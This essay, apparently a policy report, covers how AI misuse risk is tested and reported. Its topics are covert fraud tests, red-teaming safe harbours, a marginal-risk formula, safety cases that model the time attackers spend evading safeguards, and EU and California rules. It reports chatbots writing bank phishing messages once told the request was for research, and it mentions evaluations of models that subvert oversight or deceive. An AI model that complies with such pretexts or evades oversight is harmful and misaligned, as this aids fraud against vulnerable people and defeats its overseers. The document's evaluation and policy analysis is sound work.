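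A good compromise is to get consent well in advance. Volunteers would agree to receive one test call within the next six months, and could rule out subjects they would find distressing. The caller would make a harmless request and explain the test as soon as the person agreed or refused. A researcher would listen and end the call if the person became upset. Researchers could then compare calls from the first week with calls from the sixth month to see whether people became less wary with time. If compliance rose, the rate from the early calls was too low an estimate of how often an unprepared person would comply.

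A test that uses a cloned voice also needs the consent of the person whose voice is copied. Calls in which a relative seems to be in danger are also the most likely to frighten people, and they had the highest compliance rate of the AI scams in Heiding and colleagues' survey. Because of these ethical limits, there is less direct evidence about this fraud than about others, even though it is one of the most worrying.

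Researchers can't ethically let a fraud continue until someone loses money, so they can't directly measure how many of the people who click on a link or answer a call would go on to pay. Testing only volunteers also leaves out people who would never join a study, some of whom may be easier to deceive. Crime reports do cover real victims. Heiding and Lermen cite FBI data in which more than 147,000 Americans aged 60 or over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, or about $33,000 each on average. But those totals don't separate frauds that used AI from the rest, and they leave out victims who never reported a loss.

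### Testing a product against its terms of use

Covert testers of a public product usually break its terms of use. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies prohibited attempts to bypass safeguards. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. A researcher who loses an account may also lose the means to do other work, and a company could sue under American laws on computer access or copyright. Graduate students lack the congressional backing that the GAO had when it covertly tested four chatbots.

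Longpre and colleagues found that these risks influence what researchers study. Some researchers choose milder attacks. Much of the work had concentrated on Meta's Llama models, which people can run without an account, and on OpenAI's models, which were capable, widely used and available through an API. These findings come from informal discussions among people who do such research, so they leave out anyone the rules deterred completely.

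A company that tolerates misuse testing can look worse than one that restricts it. If one company lets researchers test its products freely and another bans them within a day, researchers will publish more failures in the first company's products, even if those products are safer. Criminals ignore the terms of use, so they may find weaknesses that researchers never looked for.

Longpre and colleagues propose two protections. With a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its systems in good faith, respect privacy, avoid causing harm and report what they find. With a technical safe harbour, it also agrees not to penalise their accounts, or at least to restore them after a fair appeal. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers beforehand, so that the company is not the only judge of good faith. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing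 safe harbour to some research on model safety.

A company's promise not to take legal action can't prevent a criminal prosecution. CyberScoop reports that the US Justice Department said four years ago that it would no longer seek charges for good-faith security research under the main federal law on computer crime. It was less clear how far such protections covered tests of AI behaviour. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise to take no legal action, to relax some of their terms, and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them.

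A company's promise to protect researchers covers only the systems it owns or controls. Researchers testing every stage of a phone scam would need similar promises from the providers of the language model, the voice and the telephone line. If only one provider agreed, the safest test for researchers would be limited to that company's product and would not show how easily a fraudster could switch to another.

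Providers worry that criminals will claim to be researchers. In Reuters' tests, four chatbots at first refused to write fake messages from the tax authorities or major banks, but agreed when told the request was for research. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who said he had collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies he had broken into. HackerOne's definition of good faith excludes research done for extortion, but a company may not discover the motive until later.

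Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic investigated some scientists but couldn't determine whether their work was legitimate, since research that leads to vaccines can also help people make dangerous pathogens. It banned their accounts as a precaution. One of the scientists had asked for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more harmful, apparently planned for a military institute.

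Companies are right to give no weight to a user's claim in a chat to be a researcher, so they have to verify researchers in some other way. But if a company knows which accounts belong to researchers, the test is no longer covert. A university could solve this by vetting the researchers and keeping a sealed list of their accounts. The company would ban these accounts whenever it would ban anyone else's, so the researchers would still face the safeguard they are testing, and it would restore the accounts when the university revealed the list.

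### Deciding what to publish

Details that help other researchers repeat a test can also help criminals. Evaluators can limit this danger in several ways, each of which affects who can check the result.

| Practice | Danger it reduces | Who can still check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold altered model weights | Criminals using the dangerous version | Anyone able to repeat the training, if the original weights are public; otherwise the company and those it admits |
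| Describe a bypass only in general terms | Criminals copying the method | The provider and researchers who get the details privately |
| Warn the provider before publishing | Criminals using the method before a fix | Anyone, but only until the provider changes the product |
| Give full results to governments alone | Hazardous details spreading | Agencies with the necessary staff and access |

Warning the provider first usually has the fewest drawbacks when the provider can fix the weakness. Longpre and colleagues give 90 days as the usual period before researchers may publish. But the fix can make the original result impossible to repeat. When Reuters told Google that Gemini had written a phishing email for use against older people, Google retrained it and declined to explain the changes. Outsiders can test the new version but can't repeat the original test. Testers should therefore save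 the full exchanges, with the date and model version, before they contact the company. The company could also keep the old version available to independent evaluators.

A fix does nothing for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the case for permanently withholding the details of the method is stronger. Testers can still publish how many attempts they made, how many failed, how long the work took and how skilled they were. This information is of little use to an attacker, but without it readers can't tell whether the safeguards failed easily or only after weeks of expert effort. Longpre and colleagues warn that, without clear guidance, cautious researchers share findings only with close contacts, which makes the work harder to reproduce.

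For the most hazardous results, Bowen and colleagues recommend giving full methods and data to government bodies such as AI safety institutes, which would publish summaries. At a minimum, companies would say publicly whether a model had crossed each danger threshold. The public would have to trust those bodies, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how narrowly a model missed a threshold. If the most alarming results are also the most likely to stay secret, the public record will make AI systems look safer than they are. Secrecy can also make exaggerated claims of danger hard to challenge. Anthropic did not name the researchers, institutions or countries in its biology cases, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether the bans were justified.

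*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends documenting each test well enough for another auditor or an oversight body to repeat it, even if the public sees only a redacted report. It also recommends setting the questions, measures and criteria for success before anyone knows the results. This is especially valuable for a secret test, because readers can't see whether the testers changed the criteria afterwards.

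The test questions may also need protection. In subjects such as biology, the questions and answers can contain dangerous information. Publishing them also lets developers train models on them, which would raise the scores without making the models more capable in general. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests adding distinctive marker data to the questions so that evaluators can detect whether a model was trained on them. A second team with confidential access to the questions could then repeat the test on the same model and publish its scores without releasing the questions.

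## Estimating and reporting the risk

Estimating harm requires combining test results with facts about attackers that no test of a model provides. A company can know that its model beats experts on an exam, and that its product withstood 95 out of 100 attackers, without knowing whether to expect one extra crime a year or twenty.

### A simple estimate

Suppose that people make *N* attempts at some harm each year, and that each attacker has a chance *b* of obtaining the system's full help. An attempt succeeds with probability *p*₁ with that help and *p*₀ with the best alternative, which might be a search engine, an accomplice or another AI model. Attackers who don't get the help fall back on the alternative, so the expected number of successes is *N* × (*b* × *p*₁ + (1 − *b*) × *p*₀). Without the system it would be *N* × *p*₀. The difference is the marginal risk:

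added successes = *N* × *b* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

In an invented case, attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, and the system's help raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 1% to 3%. Ten of the attempts would succeed without that help.

| Situation | *b* | Added successes a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attacker gets full help, as with public weights | 100% | 20 | 30 |
| Safeguards stop most attackers | 5% | 1 | 11 |
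| A bypass spreads | 60% | 12 | 22 |

The last row assumes that the bypass works all year. If the company fixes it after a month, and attempts are quick and spread evenly over the year, the year's total is about 1.9 added successes instead of 12. Repair time can therefore matter as much as how well the safeguards did before release.

Each term needs its own evidence.

| Term | Where the figure comes from | A common error |
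|---|---|---|
| *N* | Crime reports, account logs and expert estimates | Counting only the attempts that somebody noticed |
| *b* | Attacks on the product as shipped, by testers with the skill and time in the attacker profile | Using the failure rate for one attempt when attackers make many |
| *p*₁ | An uplift study or whole-task test with safeguards removed | Reading an exam score as a chance of success |
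| *p*₀ | The comparison group in that study, using the best tools attackers can already get | Giving that group only a search engine |

The gap between *p*₁ and *p*₀ is usually the hardest part to measure. A trial needs about 770 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3%. Hong and colleagues recruited a tenth of that total for their laboratory trial. Researchers therefore tend to measure success at easier stages of a task, and someone then has to judge how often people who pass those stages would complete an attack.

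#### When a rival model improves

If someone publishes an open-weight model that gives attackers a 2.5% chance of success, *p*₀ rises to 2.5%. The system in the example then adds at most 5 successes a year, and 0.25 with its safeguards working, even though its developer has done nothing to make it safer. The number of successes expected without the system rises from 10 to 25, which is why Wallace and colleagues warned against judging each open release by marginal risk alone.

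A rival with its own safeguards raises *p*₀ by less. If only one attacker in ten can get the rival's full help, the average chance of success without the new system is 1.15%, and the new system could still add as many as 18.5 successes. An evaluator who compares a model with its rivals therefore has to attack the rivals too, to find out how hard they are to misuse.

### What the estimate leaves out

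Partial help to many attackers can add more risk than full help to a few. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 attackers defeat the safeguards completely, while another 300 get partial help that raises their chance of success from 1% to 1.5%. The first group accounts for one added success and the second for 1.5. An evaluation that counts only complete bypasses would miss more than half of the added successes.

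The formula also treats all attackers as alike, but those who get past safeguards are likely to be more skilled than those who don't. If the AI raises their chance of success only from 4% to 5%, because they were already fairly capable, it adds 0.5 expected successes across the 50 of them instead of one. They could also gain more than a beginner would. Testers should therefore measure *b*, *p*₁ and *p*₀ for the same kind of attacker, because multiplying an expert's bypass rate by a beginner's uplift gives a figure that doesn't apply to either.

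Ease can draw in people who would not otherwise have tried. To allow for this, write *N*₀ for the number of attempts without the system and *N*₁ for the number with it. If every attacker gets full help:

added successes = *N*₁ × *p*₁ − *N*₀ × *p*₀

If 500 newcomers join the 1,000 existing attackers, the increase is 45 − 10 = 35 successes. Putting 1,500 into the original formula gives only 30, because it also subtracts 5 successes for the newcomers, as if they would have attacked anyway.

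For telephone fraud, this correction can change the estimate from negative to positive. A gang's human callers might make 1,000 calls and succeed in 1% of them, while the software that replaces them makes 30,000 calls and succeeds in 0.5%. The original formula gives minus 5 because each call is less likely to succeed, but the number of victims rises from 10 to 150. A study that compares the persuasiveness of single calls would report no uplift.

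Safeguards can work in the opposite direction by deterring people. If 100 attackers are refused, worry that they have left a record and give up altogether, there is one fewer successful attack, which cancels the one added by the 5% bypass rate. An attacker who plans a crime through a monitored account may also leave evidence that leads to an arrest before the attack, while one who uses a downloaded model leaves the developer no evidence. Evaluators have little data on either deterrence or detection, so it would be unwise to count on them.

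Severity should be reported separately from the expected number of successful attacks. An estimate of 0.01 added successes a year means about one in a century. That is trivial if each success is a $5,000 fraud, but if each is an attack that kills 10,000 people, it means 100 expected deaths a year, although in most years nobody would die.

### How safety cases turn the cost of a bypass into risk

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) explains that a developer can base a safety case for misuse on the model's inability or on its safeguards. In the terms above, the developer must show either that *p*₁ is hardly higher than *p*₀ or that *b* is small.

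A single value of *b* is hard to measure, though, because someone who keeps trying long enough will get past almost any safeguard. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues uses time instead. They reason that safeguards slow attackers down and some attackers give up when a project takes too long.

Their calculation starts with three estimates from threat experts: *a*, the number of attempts a year; *D*, the average damage from a success; and *f*(*t*), which describes how much time attackers are willing to invest. If *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after investing time *t*, the yearly risk is:

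*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer works this out once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds. Experts estimate the curve *p*(*t*) for attackers with no assistant, and use capability tests to estimate it for attackers with an unrestricted one. The curve for the safeguarded product comes from shifting the unrestricted curve to the right:

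*p*(safeguarded) at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) = *p*(unrestricted) at time *r*/*Q*

Here *r* is the number of harmful requests the model has answered for the attacker, *Q* is how many he would make per day with an unrestricted model, and *E*(*r*) is the extra time he spends evading safeguards to get *r* answers. Red-teamers supply *E*(*r*). The developer grades each answer they obtain from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as good as the unrestricted model's, so partial help counts too.

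In a hypothetical example, an attack takes 100 requests and the attacker makes two a day, so it takes 50 days with an unrestricted model. Evading safeguards adds 60 days, for a total of 110, and the same work would take 150 days without AI. Only attackers who finish the project can succeed, and 3% of them do.

| | Days needed | Attackers who persist that long | Successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
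| No AI | 150 | 5% | 1.5 |
| Safeguarded product | 110 | 10% | 3 |
| Unrestricted model | 50 | 40% | 12 |

The unrestricted model adds 10.5 successes and the safeguarded product adds 1.5. But if 20% of attackers, rather than 10%, would persist for 110 days, the product's figure triples to 4.5. That percentage is based on experts' guesses about how long attackers would persist, not on the red team's work.

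Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their model's six assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose conservative versions of all of them. One assumption is that the number of attempts stays fixed, which rules out newcomers. Another is that the assistant affects risk only by saving time. That seems doubtful for a beginner who couldn't do some step alone however long he tried, unless the developer keeps the no-AI curve near zero.

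The safety case is a hierarchy of claims. The top claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the risk above a set threshold. It rests on claims that the assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one particular route, that the tests are conservative and the company will respond in time, and that the safeguards will stay in place. The safety case lists "expert assessment" as the evidence for several supporting claims, including that the test requests are representative and that the model's figures are cautious enough. A regulator should probably spend more time on those claims than on the red team's results, which are easier to check.

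The method suits slow projects that need many answers, but not a fraud that needs only one script. If evasion takes 60 days for 100 requests, it averages little more than half a day per request. When there are too many routes to test, Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing harmful tasks that are especially easy or close to innocent uses. They reason that someone who can't get help with those probably can't get help with the rest.

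### How the choice of version flatters or alarms

A press officer could truthfully write three headlines from the figures in the first example: "AI triples attackers' success rate", "Safeguards stop 95% of attackers", or "Model adds one success per thousand attempts". The first describes a model with its safeguards removed. The second describes the product but omits what happens to the other 5%. The third is the most informative for a hosted release, but it is badly wrong if the company is about to publish the weights.

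*STREAM (ChemBio)* lists one form of this among selective disclosure practices: companies report results only for models with safeguards, which makes the models look less dangerous than they would be once somebody bypassed those safeguards. *STREAM* also cites companies that compared their models with competitors' outdated scores in tests of general ability, and says similar problems could arise in safety.

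Comparisons with rivals' models are the easiest to make misleading. If a company tests its own model with safeguards on and a rival's open-weight model with refusals removed, its own will look harmless by comparison. This may help a customer decide which of two services is harder to abuse, but it is the wrong way to estimate how much risk the company's model would add if its weights leaked.

Readers become alarmed when they make the opposite substitution and treat a result from an unrestricted model as a fact about the public product. For instance, AISI's results against its hardest network are evidence about *p*₁, so using them to describe the danger from an ordinary subscription also requires a value for *b*.

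### A reporting checklist

A reader can repeat the calculations above, or dispute them, only if the report on the test contains seven things.

| Item | What to state | In STREAM's summary list? |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Exact model and date; app or developer interface | Yes |
| Safeguards | Which layers were on or off, and how testers removed any | Yes |
| Attacker assumed | Access, skill, budget, time and aim | Partly, as the "threat model" |
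| Elicitation effort | Tools, training, hours and attempts | Yes |
| Refusals | Their number, separate from wrong or useless answers | No separate question |
| Baseline | The people or tools compared, including models attackers already have | Yes, mainly for human baselines |
| Uncertainty | Number of runs, a range for the result, and which attacks nobody tried | Yes, except for untried attacks |

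An entry for a voice-cloning product might read as follows, with invented figures. In November 2026, six testers with no programming skill used the consumer app with every safeguard on. They had a budget of $500 and one week each. They made 240 attempts to copy a consenting colleague's voice without giving the proof of consent the product requires. The product refused 190 times, produced an unusable copy 38 times and produced a good one 12 times. The success rate was 5%, with a 95% range of about 3% to 9%, though the range is probably wider because each tester made many similar attempts. The same testers each made a good copy within two hours using a free open-weight tool, so the product's refusals would delay a fraudster by an afternoon at most.

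STREAM's list has 28 questions, some of which are alternatives, and several go beyond the seven. It asks for a sample question and answer, the level of agreement between graders, and what results would have ruled a dangerous ability in or out. It also asks how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed about what they meant. Those last two questions are easy to answer and hard to fake, and the answers help a reader judge whether the test could have changed the decision. Where publishing details would be hazardous, STREAM asks the company to show them to an independent body and print that body's statement.

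STREAM grades the quality of the report, so a company that describes a poor test perfectly can still score well. It also covers only benchmark tests in chemistry and biology, although according to the STREAM paper it would be relatively simple to extend to hacking. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied STREAM to three developers' reports from spring 2025, partly to find out which of its recommendations are hard to follow.

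UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles that form a step-by-step plan. As Clymer and colleagues apply them, the developer first identifies the attacker and the scenario that the safeguards must deal with, then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence about them, and finally argues that they are good enough. This plan sensibly puts the checklist's third item first, because the later steps depend on it.

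In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued the second public draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The draft is voluntary guidance on handling misuse risk as a whole, with appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on hacking. A company can use it to organise its work, but STREAM's questions are more useful to a reader who wants to check one published result.

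### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to do so. Signing it is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act, but signatories accept fairly specific rules about testing.

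The most important rules for the choice of version concern elicitation. Testers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They must also match the expected use of the model, including the tools that other companies are likely to connect to it. For a voice model, testers would have to work at least as hard as a fraud gang would, and test the model with a telephone line attached if call centres are going to use it that way.

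Under the Code, signatories also test their safeguards under attack, including by fine-tuning, and test them more thoroughly the more the release decision depends on them. Evaluation teams get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". The phrase "if it exists" leaves a gap, because some companies never make such a version. But the Code lists fine-tuning among its methods of elicitation, and it calls for companies to give evaluators the engineering support to find refusals that artificially lower a capability estimate. A company that left refusals in place and reported the low score would have trouble reconciling that with either provision.

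Before release, the signatory sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model fully elicited, a comparison that also appeared in an earlier draft. It must explain how scores differ between versions and settings, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection helps prevent the signatory from showing only reassuring refusals.

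The Code is less strict about the estimate itself. Signatories have to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can use words such as "unlikely" and "high". They also add a safety margin for weak elicitation and for safeguards that attackers may get around. In the invented example, a company that measured *b* at 5% might base its decision on 15%, which would raise its estimate from one added success to three. The Code doesn't specify how wide the margin should be.

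Signatories must have independent evaluators test a model before it goes on the market, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they can't find anyone qualified. After release, they give selected evaluators free access to the most capable public version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. These protections are close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but they cover only evaluators to whom the company has given access.

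The Code always treats four kinds of risk as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale hacking; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation covers deception aimed at large populations or at high-stakes decision-makers, so an automated fraud campaign against a whole country's bank customers might qualify, but a single call in a cloned voice almost certainly wouldn't.

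#### What applies since August 2026

Providers have had to meet these obligations since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can now demand information and access to models, require measures to reduce risk, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission says it will still begin with technical discussions and use these powers where those aren't enough.

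The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the EU's delay to its rules for high-risk AI systems doesn't directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. It also cites a report that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate for the work. Requesting access to an unrestricted model achieves little unless the office has people who can elicit the model's abilities.

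### State law in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to say how much outside evaluators were involved. As signed, the act doesn't specify which version of the model developers must test. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so it excludes ordinary telephone fraud.

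The Act has its own marginal-risk rule, which excludes risk from information that people can already find in much the same form, provided that the source isn't another AI foundation model. In the formula's terms, a developer can't raise *p*₀ by pointing to a rival's chatbot. This stops developers from justifying a series of small increases in risk by comparing each new model with existing ones. The EU Code takes the opposite approach to security, exempting a model from its security commitments if at least one downloadable model is more capable. A company therefore doesn't have to protect a model when attackers could download a better one.

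### What outside assessors can check

Most readers can't verify any of the seven items on the checklist, so they have to trust the company or an outsider to whom it has given access. Outside evaluators have usually tested models remotely, shortly before release. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026, with access to the final version, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw reasoning. That access is enough to compare the two versions independently. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

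Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this isn't enough, partly because many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model. For example, an outsider with remote access can't see whether a monitoring system covers every product, or what staff do when it raises an alarm. Apollo is mainly concerned with AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, but the argument applies equally to fraud, where a quick ban may stop a scheme from making money.

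Companies began to give outside evaluators access in the autumn. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had employee-like access, and that the company could require narrow redactions in their reports but not veto them. OpenAI announced in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring, each within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

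The two pilots with the clearest published scope have little to do with misuse. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six people spent four months studying whether models try to subvert their own training or oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating. A favourable report from either would not show that the safeguards against using models for fraud or weapons are effective.

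Critics have focused on the assessors' access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which helps readers judge how far to trust a report that finds no problems.

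Assessors with good access inside a company could settle several disputes about misuse tests by confirming which version produced a published score, whether the filters in the test match those in the live product, how many refusals the testers counted as failures, and how long abusive accounts stay open. These facts would help them estimate *b* and *p*₁, but they mostly couldn't measure the other two terms. A company's logs record only the attackers it noticed, so they give at best a lower limit for *N*, and the tools that determine *p*₀ mostly belong to other companies or are on attackers' own machines.
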